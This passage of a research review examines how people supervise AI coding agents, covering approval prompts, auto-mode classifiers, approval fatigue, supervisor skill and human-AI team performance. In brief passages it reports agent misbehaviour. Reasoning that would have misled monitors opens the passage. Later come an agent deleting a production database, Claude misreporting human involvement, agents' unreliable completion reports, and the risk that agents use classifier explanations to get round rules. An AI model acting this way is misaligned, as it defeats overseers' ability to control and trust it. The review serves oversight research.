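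An agent's written reasoning can also mislead whoever reviews it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior because the model's reasoning, though invalid, justified its actions. A reviewer would therefore need to compare an agent's reflections with the commands it ran and their results.

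## How people supervise agents that run for longer

Comparing an agent's reasoning with its commands takes time, and a longer run produces more of both. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom also worked at Microsoft. The developers set limits before the work began, planned with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. Many harnesses also ask a person to approve individual actions.

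### Where each kind of supervision can catch a mistake

| Form of supervision | What the person sees | When they can stop a mistake | How the effort grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command or tool call | Before it runs | With every step that needs approval |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps | Before the work starts | With the number of plans and revisions |
| Watching and interrupting | Actions and messages as they appear | During the run, often after the first harmful action | With the length and speed of the run |
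| Reviewing finished work | The result, and perhaps the trajectory | Afterward, if the effects are reversible | With the size of the result and the record |

Even when a person approves each action, the prompt may not show what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but permits whatever code is in the script. Plans leave out even more. The shop owner could approve "email the invoices" without seeing that the agent will use last year's address list. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about wrong details in individual commands.

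A person watching the run might notice the wrong list, but only if they read quickly enough. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database in nine seconds. Reviewing finished work allows more time, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that later review is not enough when an action is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable.

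Asking the owner to approve more actions does not always catch more bad ones. Suppose the harness asks about 200 actions and the owner spends 15 seconds on each, or 50 minutes in total. By the end the owner is barely reading, and catches only 20% of the bad actions overall. If the harness asked only about the ten riskiest actions, the owner would spend two and a half minutes and might catch 80% of the bad ones among them. The owner would then catch more bad actions than before if those ten included more than a quarter of all the bad ones. However, the harness would have to be able to identify the risky actions.

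### Anthropic's study of its own users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studies how people supervise agents in ordinary use. Its data, from late 2025 and early 2026, come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and from a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. The API sample covers many more products, but Anthropic cannot link the calls into sessions.

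Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of them. Among users with 750 sessions, the rate was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns for users with about ten sessions to around 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then shortened somewhat. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

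On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. In the SWE-chat logs, interruptions were more common than questions, so which is more common depends on the users and on how researchers count. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common causes were as follows.

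| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
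| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In the programming-interface sample, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified 0.8% of all calls as irreversible. Even that low rate can matter in a long job, because a run of 300 calls would include two or three irreversible ones on average.

Claude also made these classifications, so the company's model was classifying the use of the company's own products. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying conversations. Where staff could check, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none, so the true rates may be lower.

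Later figures suggest that many people avoid permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. These figures are not directly comparable with the February ones, which tracked auto-approve use by users' experience.

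Auto mode is a compromise in which a program called a classifier reviews actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March, and Anthropic released it to all users in July. Anthropic, which sells the product, reports that auto mode is safer than the way people typically handle prompts.

Cursor has a similar system. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. When the classifier blocks an action, it first sends an explanation to the agent, which can often find a safer route. This saves the user time, but an agent that treats refusals as obstacles could also use the explanation to get around the rule.

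### More interruptions, but not necessarily better ones

Anthropic suggests that experienced users change their strategy, approving less and monitoring more. This is plausible, but the data do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Suppose every 1,000 turns contain 50 serious mistakes. A new user interrupts 50 of those turns and stops 20 of the mistakes. A year later, the same user interrupts 90 turns in every 1,000 but still stops only 20 mistakes.

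The increase could have other causes. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one when asked, while someone using auto-approve has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. To find out whether experienced users supervise better, researchers would need to know where the agent made mistakes and how many of them each user stopped before they did harm.

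In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the visible checks, and in two it passed those checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions included a warning that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 usable cases. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed it. People who often gave agents multi-step work did no better than those who seldom did. Programming skill made a clearer difference. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

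Counting a supervisor's actions may be a poor way to measure this skill. Participants who caught a defect spent about 11 minutes on the task, compared with six for those who missed it, and spent a larger share of that time not typing. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, so they might have stopped checking sooner.

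The experiment shows that confidence and familiarity with agents are weak evidence that someone will catch an error. But its tasks were much shorter than a typical long run, and most participants were not advanced programmers, so the result does not show that experienced Claude Code users supervise badly.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention after approving many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives it as a reason for reducing approval prompts. According to Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added Auto Mode to Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic found that users approve 93% of prompts. That rate alone does not establish fatigue, since a careful person would approve 97% of requests if 97% were sound.

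Following the same people over time gives better evidence. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of reviewers' histories to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth of their histories, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

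In the same software projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' requests rose, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient with everyone. The size of the agents' requests hardly changed.

Yu and colleagues consider fatigue the most likely explanation, but the agents' code may also have improved. All four agents with enough data to compare received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure the quality of their code. The drop in comments fits either explanation, because better code needs fewer corrections. Reviewers also took longer to respond, with the median wait rising from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but much of the wait may have been time in a queue.

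People can also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had auto-approved the action, and in 31 the prompts gave too little information, with some reports involving both. Clearer prompts would not have helped the users who had turned them off.

### Can supervising an agent weaken the supervisor?

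Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that fatigue is part of a larger problem, which they call "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor has to stay alert, understand what the agent is doing and know the work well enough to recognize a mistake. Agents produce more actions and text than a person can easily follow, often while the person is also trying to finish their own work. As the agent takes over more of that work, the person gets less practice at it.

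Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in 1983. A more reliable machine needs help less often, so its operator is less prepared to help when it does. Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, tired supervisors who approve work quickly could reward agents for writing confident reports that are easy to skim. They present this feedback loop as a risk but do not demonstrate it in a working system.

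Mitchell and colleagues draw on several kinds of evidence for the loss of skill. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied how operators of automated systems perform when they have to take over. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study of endoscopists exposed to AI during colonoscopies. Kosmyna and colleagues reported the same year that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. For coding agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on interviews and personal accounts.

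Of these studies, the colonoscopy study is the most relevant to skilled workers, but none measured how well the same people caught an agent's mistakes before and after months of supervising one. Brain connectivity is only indirect evidence of whether someone can find an error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of agents did no worse than others at finding defects, but a single session with 36 people is a weak test of long-term decline.

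Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize as the plan unfolds. They also argue that better training won't make oversight unnecessary, because people's needs conflict and flexible systems will still fail.

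Better agents could reduce total harm even if their supervisors got worse. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of jobs and its supervisor catches 60% of those mistakes, so mistakes get through in 4% of jobs. If a later agent makes serious mistakes in only 2% of jobs and its supervisor catches 20% of them, mistakes get through in 1.6% of jobs. The later agent does more total harm only if its uncaught mistakes are on average more than 2.5 times as harmful. They might be, because agents with longer tasks and wider permissions can do more damage before anyone notices.

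### Asking only about actions that matter

A harness could prompt the user only before actions that are hard to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests recording low-risk navigation and checking it afterward, but requiring a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions. It also recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins, which make more actions reversible. For example, the invoice agent could prepare its emails without approval but would need approval to send them.

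*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks entirely. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that an agent waiting for approval of an action hold back only the steps that depend on it. The invoice agent, for example, could continue with next month's price list while it waits.

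To rank actions, the harness has to know what they do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model label tools from their descriptions and then simulated a ban on each type of action. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user when the model was unsure changed these rates to 11% and 7%. The model was often confident when it was wrong, so asking did not catch most of its mistakes.

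Yan also tested whether people could protect themselves by writing their own rules. The analysis covered 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them. One group approved every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

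| Result per person | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts during the day | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with their own rules blocked the fewest excess actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action. It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with a model reviewer, but this difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

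The rules alone rarely let excess actions through, since participants had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw. Fewer prompts therefore did not make people more careful in this test, contrary to what a simple account of approval fatigue would predict.

Yan's comparison cannot identify the cause, because the three designs differed in several ways and later participants were assigned only to the rule-writing group. Participants may also have welcomed some of the excess actions. Nearly everyone who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, although the task did not require the call. The session took about 11 minutes, so it does not show what happens after months of prompts.

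### Permissions that people can change

A permission that suits one task may not suit the next. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, treat this as part of the larger problem of how people and agents adjust to each other during use. Their framework has five questions, which they illustrate with an agent that books flights.

| Principle | Question | What the booking agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | How do people and agents reach a shared understanding of the aim? | Check which airports and prices count as "convenient" and "affordable" |
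| Process | When should the agent act, ask, defer or pause? | Ask before using a personal card if the company account has expired |
| Evaluation | How do they agree on what counts as success? | Report that the flight lands 30 minutes after the requested deadline |
| Adaptation | What should the agent carry forward? | Offer to switch back when the company account works again |
| Recalibration | How do people adjust their trust and expectations? | Explain that an airport preference applies to this booking only |

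The personal card shows why people need to be able to edit permissions. The user may accept using it once because the company account has failed, then keep accepting it out of convenience until it becomes the usual method. In a position paper with no experiment, Long and Chilton suggest keeping permissions and preferences where the user can see and revise them. Yan's participants set their rules only once, before the simulated day, so that study does not show whether revising them later would help.

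### Showing evidence of the work

*CURA* (2026) found that agents' reports that they had finished were a poor guide to whether they had failed, and built an alarm based on signs such as the agent's effort and changes on the screen. When the alarm called in a stronger overseer on 38 runs, the system recovered 23 of 70 failures.

People may also judge work better if they can see the evidence for each requirement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of presenting an agent's work. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks were not balanced between the displays, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's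 process had seemed reasonable.

The researchers then linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. They compared this display with the ordinary record of the agent's steps by having twelve people use both.

| Result | Ordinary record | Linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
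| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but the gain in accuracy was too small to be reliable. They also became more confident when they were wrong. The display may have contributed to this because it used the agent's own reasoning to decide which requirements the agent had met. If that reasoning was wrong, the display could show a green check mark for a requirement the agent hadn't met. For the invoice job, a bank record or a test written by someone else would be more independent evidence.

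### Practice for supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues also propose regular work without AI, training in how to find errors, breaks, and rotation between tasks. They recommend that the person who approves work should not benefit from its approval. A harness could prompt supervisors to record their own view before they see the agent's. For example, the shop owner might estimate an invoice total before reading the agent's figure. These proposals draw on research in other settings, and Mitchell and colleagues do not test them on people who supervise agents.

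Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the supervisor finds them. Airport security uses a similar method, adding images of threats to X-ray scans of baggage. Planted errors would directly measure how often supervisors catch mistakes, which approval and interruption rates cannot do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring supervisors this way could become workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without supervising better.

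Such errors might have to be frequent. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly. When there was one correct task between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they caught one of 11. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but any extra vigilance after a visible failure may have faded after one correct task.

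## Whether people and agents together do better work

A supervisor who misses many of an agent's mistakes may still do better work with the agent than without it, though the agent might have done better still on its own. Whether the pair does better than the person alone is therefore a separate question from whether it does better than the agent alone.

### Better than the person, worse than the AI

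In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish augmentation, where a person and an AI together outperform the person alone, from synergy, where they outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In one experiment they discuss, people saw an AI's prediction for each case before deciding.

| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Pair against person | Pair against better of the two |
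|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI made people much better at spotting fake reviews, but its own answers, left alone, would have been more accurate still.

The difference depends on what happens when only one of the two is right. Let *p* be the person's accuracy, *m* the AI's, and *q* the chance that the pair settles on the right answer when exactly one of them has it. If their errors are independent, and the pair always fails when both are wrong, then

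pair's accuracy = *p* × *m* + *q* × [*p*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *p*)].

On the hotel reviews, only one of the two, the person or the AI, would be right in about 48% of cases, and the AI would be right in 69% of those. The pair's score implies that when only one was right, people chose the correct answer only about 60% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. On the bird images, the same calculation implies that people chose correctly in 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

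A more accurate AI is harder to improve on. If it reached 95% on the hotel reviews, people would have to choose correctly in 94% of those cases just to match it.

### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Because the experiments used different measures, they calculated Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Pairs of a person and an AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average pair would beat about 74% of people working alone. But pairs scored 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

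Pairs fell furthest below the better partner's performance when the AI was the stronger one (−0.54), and exceeded it when the person was stronger (+0.46). They also did worse than the better partner when choosing from fixed options (−0.27). On creative tasks such as writing, the estimate was +0.19, but with only 34 results the effect could be zero. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned each partner a different part of the task in advance.

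Most of those systems predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI models to find the papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

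Pairs that divided the work did better on both comparisons. This is only an association, and the analysis tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. It also covers generative AI in general, not just agents, and is slow to include new models because it uses only peer-reviewed papers.

A pair can gain more if its members notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers with the help of 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. An AI reviewer therefore adds useful criticisms to a human panel, while reviewers on an all-AI panel would repeat each other more.

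These comparisons also leave out tasks that one partner cannot attempt alone. An agent often lacks information that only the person has. In the SWE-Clar tests, agents solved far more software tasks when they could ask the client questions first. A study that gives the AI complete instructions therefore leaves out much of what the person would contribute.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

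METR's trials compare developers who may use AI with developers who may not, so they measure augmentation only. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers list 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The result was

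change in time = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterward still believed it had saved 20%. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had an average of five years' experience with them, so they already knew much of what an AI would have had to work out.

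METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%), and the new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to report the time spent on each task.

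Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving across all ten is 23%, but if the developer submits only the first six, the trial will find 5%. METR therefore thinks the real gains were probably larger than its estimates, but the trial cannot show how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found savings of between 5% and 25%, depending on the context. A calculation that deliberately favored large effects gave 20% overall.

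Developers may also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times as high. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the chart adds little to the project. Even the value estimates may be too high, since developers in the first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

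### Faster coding and the wait for review

Records of ordinary work avoid the problem of withheld tasks, but developers still choose when and how much to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

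By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers over the same months, and linked a 1.46-fold increase to the developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at about the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI. Heavy AI users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

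The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, even though a target like this one encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers came under more pressure, because the company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
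| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers, while the number without one rose from about 61 to 245.

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But this measure does not count faults that nobody has found yet, and people who comment on less of the code have fewer chances to find them. Some evidence on approval fatigue suggests that reviewers may also become less attentive as they approve more agent-written code.

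In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. But releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

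| Increase after adopting the tool | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The 180% and 30% figures cover slightly different tools. The 180% figure includes independent agents, which cannot publish releases themselves, so Demirer and colleagues did not estimate their effect on releases. Even so, every column of the table shows a large gain in code but a small gain in releases.

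They explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work, such as review. If the earlier output grows by a factor *A* and the further work stays fixed, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

[θ × *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can replace the further work. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5 and the amount of code increases by 180%, the next stage produces only 24% more. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise its output by only 26%, because somebody still has to review and integrate the code.

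This fits what happened to reviewers in He and colleagues' study, but other explanations are possible. AI may write more lines to do the same job, and some projects may not have reached a release yet. Demand may also be limited. In four app stores, the number of new apps broadly rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

The two studies also differ on why the gains grew over time. He and colleagues found that output rose as developers gained experience with AI, and found no clear extra gain for AI users after new models came out. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early users of Claude Code rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and they credit better models more than practice. Few developers in the first study remained non-users of AI, so it could easily have missed an effect of new models.

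If review is the bottleneck, a faster coding agent will not help much. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends making teams smaller and moving people to later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software.

### Knowing the subject and knowing how to code

Some people get more from an agent than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work.

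Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task, not their programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if they could say exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow. A typical instruction from a novice led the agent to take about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert.

Sessions counted as verified successes if the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Occupation made less difference, with verified success in about 30% of sessions for people in software jobs and about 26% for people in other jobs.

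Some of the link between expertise and verified success may come from how Anthropic measured them. Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify, and users who ask for tests are also more likely to leave a passing test in the transcript. The looser measure, at least partial success, depends less on such evidence. It shows a smaller relative gap, with 77% for novices and about 91% for the rest. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the work.

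A shop owner who can't program may therefore direct the invoice agent well if they know which orders lack postal codes and why. But checking the agent's code takes different knowledge. In the experiment with hidden defects described earlier, stronger programmers found more of the defects.

### Automation or joint work

One conclusion from these studies is that the human part of the work will shrink to choosing goals and checking results. People already leave most decisions about execution to Claude Code, and on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. Once the AI is better at a step, a person who keeps overruling it may only add mistakes. If human review delays releases, better automatic checks would also allow more of the AI's work to be released.

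In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that this outcome depends on what developers decide to build. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but think economic incentives and the culture of computer science direct too much research toward it. They want more work on "white box agents", which would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they go, so that people could work on the intermediate steps.

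To build such agents, developers would need records of how people do their work as well as the finished products. Public code repositories preserve many of the steps in writing software, but law and medicine have no comparable public records. Unger and Narayanan think coding agents would replace programmers instead of helping them if the agents were trained to produce only finished programs that no person could read. They acknowledge that companies are collecting the same kinds of records to automate more jobs.

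An agent's speed also affects how people work with it. If it took 20 minutes to answer every question, the conversation would turn into delegation. A faster agent would be easier to work with, but it would have less time to think before each reply.

In the invoice job, if the agent listed its assumption that every missing postal code was a mistake, the owner could correct it before the agent wrote any code. A check of the finished program would catch the error only if someone had thought to include overseas orders. But showing people more of the process does not always help. In one of the experiments on supervision, people who saw a flowchart of an agent's steps still missed most of its wrong answers.

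Much therefore depends on whether people can check work they took no part in. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. No program can check the invoices against what the owner wants unless the owner has expressed it, and an owner who stops handling invoices may gradually lose the knowledge needed to judge them. Unger and Narayanan call their proposals tentative. A fair test of a white box agent would compare the person and agent together with the person alone and with the agent alone, but most of the experiments in *AutoAnalysis* left out the comparison with the agent alone.
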